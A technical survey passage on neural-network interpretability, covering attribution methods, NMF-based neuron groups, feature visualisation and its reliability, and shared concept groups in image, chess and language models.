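Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, factorised attributions in a network that plays CoinRun, a game where a character must avoid hazards and reach a coin. The network takes one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and outputs probabilities for its next action and a value, which estimates its chance of finishing the level, discounted for time. The researchers attributed this value to the third of the network's five convolutional layers.

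They used integrated gradients, which scales all the layer's activations up from zero together, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each neuron's average by its activation. They chose this over using only the gradient at the current activations because the gradient may change as an activation grows from zero. They approximated the average by evaluating the gradient at ten points, from 10% to 100% of the activations. Apart from the error of that approximation, the attributions add up to the network's output for the image minus its output if the whole layer were zero. Multiplying each activation by its current gradient gives attributions that add up to the output for the image only in special cases, such as when everything above the layer is linear with no constant term.

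The researchers stacked the positive and negative parts as extra rows and ran NMF on a few thousand game images together, so the groups were shared across images. With four groups, they obtained detectors for buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right. They report that when the number of groups was small, groups made from attributions usually picked out more important objects than groups made from activations. Most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, so NMF mainly selected channels here rather than combining them.

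The display helped explain particular mistakes. The network failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid it. In another scene, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the coin group responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. Elsewhere, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw group responded to the crouching character.

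To test the buzzsaw group, the researchers edited the next layer's weights to remove the effect of that group's direction. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes barely changed. The same edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised failures caused by enemies moving right from 0.12% to 0.97%, though enemies can change direction. These are strong results for groups found by attribution. However, when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited network must still have had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

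The buzzsaw group sometimes had positive and negative attributions at neighbouring positions, which was hard to explain. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated objects are the cause. If a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level and should raise the value by 2%, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both produce the right value, but in the second case the attribution seems to show that walls are bad. On unusual images, much of the attribution fell outside all the groups, and the display showed it as a separate "residual" item. Showing the residual is a sensible precaution for single images too.

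### Joining groups across layers

Attribution can also show how groups in one layer produced groups in the next, with the activity of a later group replacing the class score. To make the earlier groups fit the later ones, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* splits each earlier activation among the later groups before factorising, as described above.

Each neuron's activation is split among the later groups in proportion to the absolute values of its attributions to them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 and attributions of 2 to a later "dog head" group and −1 to a later "cat head" group. The split is 2 to 1, so the dog head group gets 4 and the cat head group gets 2. With N later groups, every channel becomes N columns, and NMF runs on this wider table. Adding the N copies of each channel back together in the recipes turns the result into a factorisation of the original layer.

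If a fur channel supports the dog head at one position and the cat head at another, its activations fall mostly into different columns, so NMF tends to separate them. In the original table, the same channel is active in both places, so factorising that table might merge them.

The article displays the result as a Sankey diagram, a flow diagram whose bands run from early groups to the later groups they affect. The width of each band represents the size of the effect. Taking absolute values keeps the table non-negative, but the share of 2 in the example goes to a group that the neuron suppressed. The factorisation cannot distinguish suppression from support, so the diagram needs the original signs to show the difference. The article anticipates that later work might replace its definition of compatible groups.

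Later researchers have kept the idea of linked groups but changed how they measure the links. *NeurFlow* (2025) connects groups of neurons in image networks and compares several attribution methods for weighting the connections. Integrated gradients performed best, though a related method called Gradient SHAP did about as well.

### When inputs interact

All these numbers divide an output among its causes, but if the causes interact, there may be no single correct division. Suppose a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. Activation times gradient gives each of them 6, for a total of 12, but the score is 6. Integrated gradients gives each of them 3, which adds up correctly, but this attribution is path-dependent because it relies on raising both activations from zero together. If one rises fully before the other starts, the one that rises second receives all 6.

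Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the path and the starting point among the choices that define an attribution method, and conclude that every method depends on assumptions. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On this view, asking which of two methods is correct is often meaningless until someone specifies what to compare the group with.

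*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges the objection and suggests that a display could show how much an attribution depends on the path. It gives two reasons to think the problem does not dominate. The mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the path hardly matters there. For layers further apart, the paper reports that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input pixels.

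The first reason holds for a single convolution, but GoogLeNet's named layers are blocks, and some of their branches apply two convolutions with a rectifier between them. The second reason is based on the authors' experience, though later work supports it for layers close to the output. A class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant, so each group's contribution is exact and does not depend on the path. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) uses this to divide a relevance map into groups with nothing left over.

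Fel and colleagues prove that activation times gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods are optimal in that layer on three tests of importance. One test removes groups in order of attribution and measures how quickly the score falls. The proof does not cover mixed4d, the layer used in the Lucid notebook, because that layer has three more blocks above it. It also assumes that the network runs on the rebuilt activations, so it doesn't account for the residual. In their experiments on ResNet-50, importance estimates became more accurate towards the end of the network.

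### Tests since 2025

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of activations and attributions in an image classifier. They ran ResNet-50 on 50,000 images and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the highest score. They then trained one sparse autoencoder on these contributions and another on the activations, and used the resulting groups to choose which channels to remove or keep.

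Groups based on contributions identified the channels needed for a class more reliably than groups based on activations. Removing 2% of the channels, taken from the two contribution groups most related to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Contribution groups also worked better in a vision transformer, though removing channels had less effect there than in ResNet-50. This is good evidence for factorising attributions when the aim is to find causes, but the groups came from thousands of images. The researchers also summed each channel's contributions over all positions and then discarded the negative totals. This can hide much of what a channel does in early layers, where channels tend to have large effects of both signs.

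Herdt and Otero Baguer tested whether groups contain enough to produce the class they are meant to explain. For each of 1,000 classes, they made six groups from up to 60 images, found one image crop that closely matched each group, and joined the six crops into a single picture. ResNet-50 assigned the picture to the intended class for 94.1% of classes when the groups came from the last convolutional layer, but only 56.3% when they came from an earlier one. These rates fell to 71.0% and 30.0% when the crops could come only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. The lower rates at the earlier layer fit the view that explanations are more reliable near the output. Because the test covers the whole procedure, it cannot separate errors in attribution from errors in grouping or crop choice.

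Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid the approximation by changing the network. Each layer computes a weighted sum with no constant term and with weights that depend on the input, and the network computes its answer only from learned features. The features' contributions therefore add up exactly to the class score, even from an early layer. Removing features in order of these contributions lowered the score faster than following the rankings from two common approximate methods, and the difference was largest in early layers. Accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points, but the method does not apply to an ordinary network such as GoogLeNet.

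An image region can matter more to a prediction than the feature that is active there. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on an aircraft classifier. Covering the image regions where selected features were active often affected the prediction, but suppressing the features had much less effect and never changed the classifier's answer. A group's heatmap may therefore cover an important part of the image even though other features carry most of the information from that part.

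Attribution also depends on what "removing" a group means. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied ten versions of a network that models motion vision in the fruit fly. The network has 604 types of connection, few enough for Dhawan to remove each in turn and measure the true effect. When removal meant setting a connection to zero, a method similar to activation times gradient predicted the effects well, with rank correlations of 0.900 and 0.886 on two behaviours. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, scored 0.777 and 0.614. Because the network models fly vision, these figures may not carry over to image classifiers.

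When removal meant replacing a connection's signal with its average from other film clips, the same attributions had a correlation of only 0.126 with the true effects. Recalculating them for that kind of removal raised the correlation to 0.872. Both versions ranked the most important connections highly, so the mismatch mainly affected the estimated sizes. Similarly, the +8 for the dog group estimates the effect of setting the group to zero. To estimate the effect of replacing the group with its average activation, a researcher would subtract that average from the group's activation before multiplying by the gradient.

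Dhawan also tried keeping only the top-ranked connections and setting all the others to zero. Even when ranking connections by their true individual effects, Dhawan needed a median of 320 to reproduce the network's behaviour on six of eight test clips. Attributions of groups always add up, but the groups' real effects may not, so removing two groups with attributions of +8 and +3 may lower the score by much more or much less than 11.

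## Showing what a group responds to

Researchers usually show what a group in an image network detects by optimising an image until it activates the group strongly, then displaying that image beside the group's heatmap. The heatmap shows only where the group was active, and an attribution estimates only how much it mattered.

### Turning a recipe into a picture

The weights in a group's recipe, its row of C, define a direction in activation space, which has one axis per channel. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, write the value of any such direction as a dot product, f(x) = v · g(x), where g(x) is the layer's activations on an image x and v is the direction. For group k, v is the recipe C[k], and the sum runs over all positions p:

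maximise Σ C[k] · A_x[p] − λR(x)

Here A_x[p] lists the channel activations at position p for the image x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Only the pixels change, not the network's weights.

The Neuron Groups notebook from Lucid passes each recipe to an objective named "direction" and produces six pictures, each 80 pixels square. It does not use the heatmaps for this, so the layout of a group's picture is unrelated to the layout of the photograph.

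The dot product ignores every channel with zero weight, so the picture can activate those channels at no cost. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists of numbers. It therefore measures only whether the activations have the same proportions as the recipe. Suppose the optimisation could produce any of three images for the dog recipe, (2, 1, 0, 0):

| Ear, fur, whiskers, stripes | Dot product | Cosine | Dot product × cosine |
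|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0, 0) | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| (5, 2, 6, 2) | 12 | 0.65 | 7.8 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The dot product alone selects the second image, which is full of whiskers. The cosine excludes that image but does not distinguish a strong response from a faint one. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine selects the first image.

### What the penalty adds

*Feature Visualization* reports that optimising an image without any penalty fills it with noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still produce strong activations. Blurring the image at every step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes much of this noise but also discourages real edges. Shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step also helps, because only patterns that withstand small changes remain. Using a second network trained to generate realistic images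 gives the most lifelike results, but a viewer cannot tell which details came from the classifier and which from the generator.

Recent work still relies on these remedies. *SALVE* (2025) visualises learned features using random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* uses magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), which treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at a typical level for photographs and changes only how the waves line up.

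The optimised image reflects both what the unit responds to and what the penalty favours. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that it is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), where s is the activation and R is the penalty. With a strong smoothness penalty, a group that detects rough fur could get a smooth picture.

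### Picture, heatmap and patches

A picture can show differences that a short label loses. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, GoogLeNet has several detectors that the label "floppy ear" would fit, but they seem to respond to slightly different levels of droopiness, ear lengths and surroundings. Groups in language models usually get written labels, which a later section covers.

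However, a single picture is only one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel whose picture contained two eyes and a downward curve, suggesting that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers optimised several images together, with an extra term that pushed them to differ. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

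Optimising an image from different random starts gives different pictures. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised images for a model of brain responses. For a region known to respond to faces, the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye from several runs. That makes it easy to choose the picture one expected, so showing several is safer.

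The heatmap links the group only to a location in the input. In a vision transformer, that location can be misleading, because attention mixes information from the whole image into every patch. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced the activations of learned features back to the patches that caused them, which often differed from the patches where the features were active. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth turned out to need eyes and a nose as well, so it detected roaring faces. Inserting the patches found by tracing changed the features' activations more effectively than inserting the most active patches.

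The last part of the display is a set of patches from real photographs. A researcher runs the network on a large set of photographs, computes the dot product with the recipe at every position, and crops the images around the highest values. The patches contain only things that occur in real images, but they also contain whatever usually appears alongside the thing the group responds to. If the top patches all show dogs on lawns, a viewer cannot tell whether the group detects the dog or the lawn. An optimised picture of grass blades and a heatmap that avoids the dog would show that it detects the lawn. Zhou and colleagues add that when patches are chosen by a cutoff, a small change in the cutoff may replace many of them and suggest a different meaning.

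### When a group's picture is clearer than its members' pictures

*Feature Visualization* includes a GoogLeNet channel whose pictures show cats, foxes and cars. Suppose this channel is grouped with two others, one that responds to cats and boats and one that responds to cats and mugs. If every response is 10 and every weight is 1, an image of a cat scores 30, while an image of a car, boat or mug scores 10. The optimisation therefore favours what the channels have in common, and the group's picture should be clearer than any of their separate pictures.

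Members of a group can also contribute different aspects of one thing. When the researchers added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black-and-white version of the mosaic.

The same addition blends unrelated things if the recipe is mixed. When the dog and the cat overlapped at every position, one of the exact factorisations had a "mostly dog" recipe of (4, 2, 3, 1). On this recipe, an image region with the pure dog pattern, (2, 1, 0, 0), scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10, and one with the pure cat pattern, (0, 0, 3, 1), also scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Because the objective adds up all positions, the picture could contain a dog in one corner and a cat in another, or only the animal that is easier to draw, in which case it would look clean and the viewer would miss half of the group.

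*Feature Visualization* reports that even random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. This is another reason a clean picture is weak evidence that a group is meaningful. The section on checking a grouping covers later experiments that asked people to compare neurons with learned directions.

### Pictures of white blood cells

Webb and colleagues made these displays for their white-blood-cell classifier, described earlier. It distinguishes lymphocytes from neutrophils, which are often hard to tell apart by eye, and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. Each image is 78 pixels square, with the cytoplasm roughly in the red channel and the nucleus roughly in the green. Before training, the researchers deleted every pixel below 20% of its channel's maximum to keep the network from learning traces of the experimental set-up.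 They did this partly because those traces might have appeared in the optimised pictures.

Many of the pictures for single channels looked alike, so the researchers grouped the channels active on one cell. They displayed a picture for each of the six groups and, below it, the group's heatmap laid over the cell. At this early layer, the pictures mostly show blocks of colour, edges and textures, with nothing as recognisable as a floppy ear. A reader therefore depends more on the heatmap, which shows where each pattern is in the cell.

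A viewer cannot tell which parts of an optimised picture matter. To address this for single channels, the researchers fed the picture back into the network, enlarged the resulting activation map, and used it to darken the regions where the channel was inactive. They then ran the darkened picture through the network to check that the activation map had stayed much the same. The technique would work for a group too, with the dot product replacing the channel's activation. The study did not test whether biologists could use the display.

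### Early tests of whether pictures can be trusted

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures help people predict a network's behaviour. They took photographs that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two versions of each, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in a different place in each version. Participants had to choose the version that activated the channel more. Before answering, they saw nine pictures optimised for the channel, nine photographs that activated it, a mixture of the two, partly blurred photographs, or nothing. The study recruited 323 people online and ran more than 12,000 trials.

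Participants were right about 67% of the time with optimised pictures, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Guessing would have scored 50%, and always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the scores. The optimised pictures contained some information, but they helped participants no more than ordinary photographs did. The test used single channels, so it does not show whether pictures of groups would help more.

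In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that their pictures no longer matched their behaviour. They replaced the pictures for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet with arbitrary ones, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the pictures for all 512 channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without any loss of accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues later showed that such manipulation is possible without changing a network's architecture, but they also described a defence. These results matter most to an auditor who receives a network from someone else.

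Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They optimised a picture for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those of real photographs. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The optimised pictures scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning they resembled photographs of their own class no more than photographs of other classes do. Their scores rose only in the last third. These pictures were optimised for classes, so the results may not apply to a group in a middle layer. A researcher could run the same check on a group by comparing the activations from its picture with those from its top patches.

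Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that a picture gives the maximum of a function. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10 and a user knows which images produce the two extremes. Many different functions share those extremes, so without further assumptions the safest prediction for a new image is 5, the same as with no picture. The researchers prove that this holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler classes of function. Because this is a worst-case result, it means pictures aren't guaranteed to help predict a unit's activation, but a picture may still be informative about a particular trained network. They advise using pictures to form hypotheses, testing those hypotheses by other means, and always showing real examples as well.

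### Evidence since 2025

Newer methods try to make generated pictures resemble real images in the activations they produce as well as in appearance. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference images, such as the top patches for a neuron, instead of maximising an activation. It records the reference activations at several layers, sorts the values in each channel, and adjusts the new image until its sorted values match. A picture filled with a hundred copies of an eye would match poorly, because real images do not produce so many high values. For hidden neurons, the method first weights each activation by its relevance to the target, which suppresses background such as the grass behind a bird. The method also applies to groups, because it can start from a weighted combination of neurons.

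In tests on pictures of whole classes in ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of the method's pictures to the intended class, against 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, recognised 66.6% of the new pictures, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In one study, 58 participants also described the new pictures in words closer to the true class. A second study, a multiple-choice test that followed an earlier protocol, also favoured the new pictures. The improvement is large, but some of it comes from the reference images, and any misleading correlation among them can carry over into the picture.

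Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images step by step. They steer it towards images that activate a chosen feature, sampling from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the steering. The result is a range of plausible images instead of a single extreme. They compared methods on 100 learned features from DINOv3, a recent vision model, at similar levels of activation. Four people who did not know which method had made the images rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new images averaged 2.92 and MACO's averaged 1.92.

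Recent pictures are much easier to recognise, but a realistic generator can make a wrong impression more convincing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

### One neuron, several meanings

The right picture for a polysemantic neuron depends on the group it appears in. The channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars may have a large weight in an animal group on one photograph and in a vehicle group on another. Optimising an image for each group's weighted combination of neurons can then produce an animal in the first case and a car in the second. An image optimised for the channel alone would mix the two.

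Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, separate a neuron's meanings by what activates it. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most and, for each image, estimate how much every neuron i in the layer below contributed to the activation of the chosen neuron k:

contribution of i = A_i × ∂A_k / ∂A_i

Each contribution is again an activation times a gradient, but the gradient is that of a neuron instead of the class score. Suppose the layer below has detectors for hair, curves and straight lines. A photograph of a dog might give contributions of (5, 1, 0) and a photograph of a maze (0, 1, 6). K-means sorts the 100 lists of contributions into clusters, and each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own example patches. For a new image, the researchers compute the contributions and choose the nearest cluster. An interface could then show only the dog examples when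 the photograph contains a dog.

In ResNet models, the method separated hairy dogs from mazes in one neuron and lipsticks from boars in another. The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar the patches in each cluster looked, and found that clustering by contributions gave cleaner sets than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer. For one neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, clustering by activations was affected by the aeroplanes and boats in some of the photographs. Clustering by contributions largely avoids this problem because contributions include only what activated the neuron.

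The main experiments set the number of clusters to two, and k-means returns two clusters even for a neuron with one meaning. The researchers found such neurons, including one for lines and one for coral, so a user should check that the two sets of patches differ in meaning. The researchers relied on CLIP to judge clarity and left human feedback for future work.

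## Deciding whether groups can be shared between inputs

The groups described so far belong to one photograph. If a researcher factorises the activations from a second photograph, its group 3 may have nothing in common with group 3 from the first. Fitting one set of groups to many inputs makes the inputs comparable, but the factorisation then fits each input less closely.

### What sharing costs and what it gains

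Two photographs might each show one dog at two positions, in a layer where only the floppy-ear and brown-fur channels are active. The activations of these two channels at the two positions are (4, 2) and (2, 1) in one photograph, and (2, 4) and (1, 2) in the other. If each photograph has its own group, the recipes are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and there is no residual.

If both photographs share a single group, its best recipe is a compromise, (1, 1), with strengths of 3 and 1.5 in both photographs. This leaves 10% of the squared activation unexplained. The group shows that "dog" is equally strong in both photographs, but not that one dog is mostly ears and the other mostly fur. Adding a second shared group would remove the error, but NMF could then give each dog its own group, and we could no longer compare the strength of "dog" between the photographs.

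For the same number of groups, groups shared across images can never fit an image better than the best groups made for that image alone, because the shared groups could also have been chosen for that image.

In return, sharing groups makes each group's heatmaps comparable between images. The group's scale is still arbitrary, but it is the same in every image, so if its heatmap is twice as bright in one photograph as in another, twice as much of the group is present.

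Extra images can also settle which grouping is right. In the earlier example where the dog and the cat overlapped at every position, mixed recipes fitted as well as one recipe per animal. If the researcher adds a photograph of the dog alone and one of the cat alone, the data then include positions with only one animal, and one recipe per animal is the only exact fit with two groups.

### Stacking the activation matrices

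The change to the method is small. The researcher flattens each image's activations as before and places the matrices on top of one another:

[A₁; A₂; …; Aₙ] ≈ [S₁; S₂; …; Sₙ] C

Each image has its own heatmaps Sᵢ, but all the images share the recipes C. For fifty photographs and GoogLeNet's layer mixed4d, the stacked matrix has 50 × 196 = 9,800 rows and still 528 columns. The NMF updates stay the same, and setting n = 1 gives the single-image method. The images may differ in size.

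Shared recipes also work for images that were not in the stack. The researcher holds C fixed and looks only for the new heatmaps:

minimise ‖A_new − SC‖², with S ≥ 0

This problem, non-negative least squares, is easier than NMF because with C fixed, a solver cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. However, C may have no group for something in the new image. A bird, for example, would then end up mostly in the residual or be represented weakly as fur.

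### Object parts across photographs

Collins and colleagues introduced this stacking for image classifiers under the name Deep Feature Factorization. They tested whether a shared group would pick out the same object throughout a set of photographs. Their main test used PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes and, after some filtering, 69 to 2,008 images per class.

For each class, they fitted one group to all the images, turned each heatmap into a mask, and drew a box around the mask's largest connected region. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with a box drawn by a person was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. On average, 42.87% of the boxes were correct, or 43.51% after a step that refined the coarse heatmaps. The best earlier method scored 41.97%. Before refinement, the share of correct boxes ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs.

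The results on five smaller sets, with 5 to 41 images each, were more mixed. The refined heatmaps overlapped with the object by 76% for elephants, compared with 75% for the best earlier method, and by 70% for pyramids, compared with 57%. But they scored only 51% for the Taj Mahal, 52% for a gymnast and 62% for the Statue of Liberty, where earlier methods had reached 91% or more.

Their test on cow and horse parts is a better argument for sharing. They fitted three groups to each animal's photographs, looked at only five of about 140 images to name the groups, and applied the names to the rest. With single-image groups, someone would have to name three groups for every photograph. On cow heads, the overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 45%, against 42% for a model trained on labelled parts. On horse heads, it was only 31%, against 47%.

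Sharing groups is easy within these sets because every image in a set shows the same kind of object. Sharing groups between two photographs with nothing in common would help little.

### Chess positions

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied stacking to the network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. All the network's inputs have the same layout, and each of its 20 main layers has 256 channels at each of the 64 squares of the board. The researchers stacked the activations from 10,000 randomly chosen positions into a matrix of 640,000 rows. They fitted 36 groups to each layer, 720 in all, and each group's heatmap is a shaded chessboard.

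Some groups had a clear meaning. One in the first layer marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. The short range fits the network's design, because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so longer moves take several layers to compute. In the third layer, the shading of one group matched the number of opposing pieces that could move to each square. Another group seemed to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

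Such meanings would be hard to identify from one position. If a heatmap shades a single square, the group might be responding to a threatened piece, a particular kind of piece, or just that part of the board. The researchers displayed every group on 50 positions and report that their interpretations held in most of them. They add that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative tests, ideally ones that change the input.

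The researchers could not explain most of the groups in the later layers. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of groups, that activations in those layers may no longer correspond to their squares on the board, or that the groups may represent something too complex to understand without the earlier layers. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), still lists explaining these groups as future work. Sharing groups between inputs therefore makes it easier to test a label, but researchers still have to find one.

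### Concepts for one class

A middle option is to share groups only among images the network puts in the same class. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) does this to explain what a classifier associates with a class such as "chain saw". It selects images by the class the network predicts, correctly or not, so that the groups also reflect the network's mistakes.

One method cuts the images into crops, enlarges each to full size and runs the network on it. In a convolutional network, it averages each channel over all positions, so each row of the activation matrix stands for a crop instead of a position. NMF then gives a "concept bank", a set of activation patterns shared across the crops. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

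Averaging over positions removes the heatmaps. To recover them for a new image, the researchers first use non-negative least squares to compute how much of each concept is present. They then compute how these amounts would change if the pixels changed. For this they use the implicit function theorem, which gives the derivative from the conditions that the final solution satisfies and takes less computation than differentiating through every step of the solver. Ordinary attribution methods can then produce a map for each concept.

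To rank the concepts for a class, they multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. They repeat this with many sets of random numbers M and compute the total Sobol index of each concept i:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Y is the network's output, and the numerator is the average variance in Y when only concept i changes. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = M₁ × M₂, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts. Unlike integrated gradients, the index does not require choosing a path when the output is a product. However, because variance has no sign, the index does not show whether a concept counts for or against the class.

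When a concept seems to mix several things, the researchers take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorise their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts. In a test, 73 volunteers placed a crop in the sub-concept instead of the broader concept in about three quarters of their answers.

The paper also measured whether the explanations helped people predict a network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means that people who saw the explanations did no better than people who saw none.

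| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without maps for each image | Best pixel heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaf | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The husky task involves a bias that recurs across many images, which shared concepts should reveal. Adding the maps for individual images helped further on this task. The fox task involves complicated errors, and no method beat the baseline on it. Shared concepts therefore seem more useful for understanding a network's recurring behavior than its unusual mistakes, but this evidence comes from only three tasks.

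Individual mistakes can still be informative. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, both common in photographs of people shovelling. The concept bank contained no spacesuit concept, so the explanation shows what the network confused the suit with but cannot be used to describe the suit itself.

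### Semi-NMF for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes every token separately. A token therefore takes the place of a position, and a row of A holds the activations of all the layer's MLP neurons on one token.

Sharing groups between inputs matters more for prompts than for images. A photograph gives 196 rows at mixed4d, while a ten-token prompt gives ten. Ten groups would reproduce those ten rows exactly if each group matched one token, without revealing any pattern.

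In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) fit groups to many sentences together. For their main experiments, they took 20 concepts from a public catalogue of learned features and had a language model write ten sentences about each. For each layer, they then factorised the activations from these 200 sentences into 100 to 400 groups.

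Many MLP neurons can output negative numbers, so the researchers use semi-NMF, which allows negative values in the recipes C. If a neuron outputs −0.5 whenever a text mentions a weekday, the weekday recipe can include that neuron with a negative weight. The token weights S remain non-negative, so a token can't contain a negative amount of a group.

Each round of the fitting has two steps. With S fixed, ordinary least squares gives the recipes directly:

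C ← (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹SᵀA

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. With C fixed, a multiplicative rule updates S. It puts the positive and negative parts of the products in separate places, so that S never becomes negative:

S ← S × √( ([ACᵀ]₊ + S[CCᵀ]₋) / ([ACᵀ]₋ + S[CCᵀ]₊) )

The multiplication, division and root apply to each entry separately, and [X]₊ and [X]₋ are the sizes of the positive and negative entries of X.

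Neither step makes the groups small, so at every round the researchers keep only the largest 1% of each recipe's weights by absolute value and set the rest to zero. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each group would have 100 members. Zeroing the other weights also limits the cancellation that signed recipes allow, because two groups can cancel only at neurons they share.

The matrix S helps with labelling, because its largest entries for a group identify the tokens that shaped it. One group in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model had its largest weights on forms of the word "resonate", and another on verbs such as "enacted" and "establishing". To test the labels, the researchers generated new sentences that fitted each label and others that did not. More than three quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the others.

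### The steering comparison

An MLP's output is the sum of each neuron i's activation times its fixed vector vᵢ. A group's recipe therefore also defines a direction in the output, f = Σ C[k, i] vᵢ. Shafran and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B by amplifying one group while the model continued the words "I think that".

The researchers tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each combination, or 112 texts per group. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, graded each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the group's concept and on how fluent it was. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either grade is low. They used the best setting for each group. On 50 examples, the model's grades agreed well with human grades, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

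The experiments compared semi-NMF with two kinds of sparse autoencoder and with difference-in-means. The first kind of autoencoder was large and public (Llama Scope and Gemma Scope). The second had only 100 features and used the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF. Difference-in-means requires choosing a concept in advance. It averages the activations over 72 sentences that express the concept, subtracts the average over 72 neutral sentences, and uses the result as the steering direction.

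Semi-NMF scored higher than the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, but the scores were modest. This table gives semi-NMF's average combined score, out of 2, in Llama-3.1-8B by the number of weights each recipe kept.

| Weights kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
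| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

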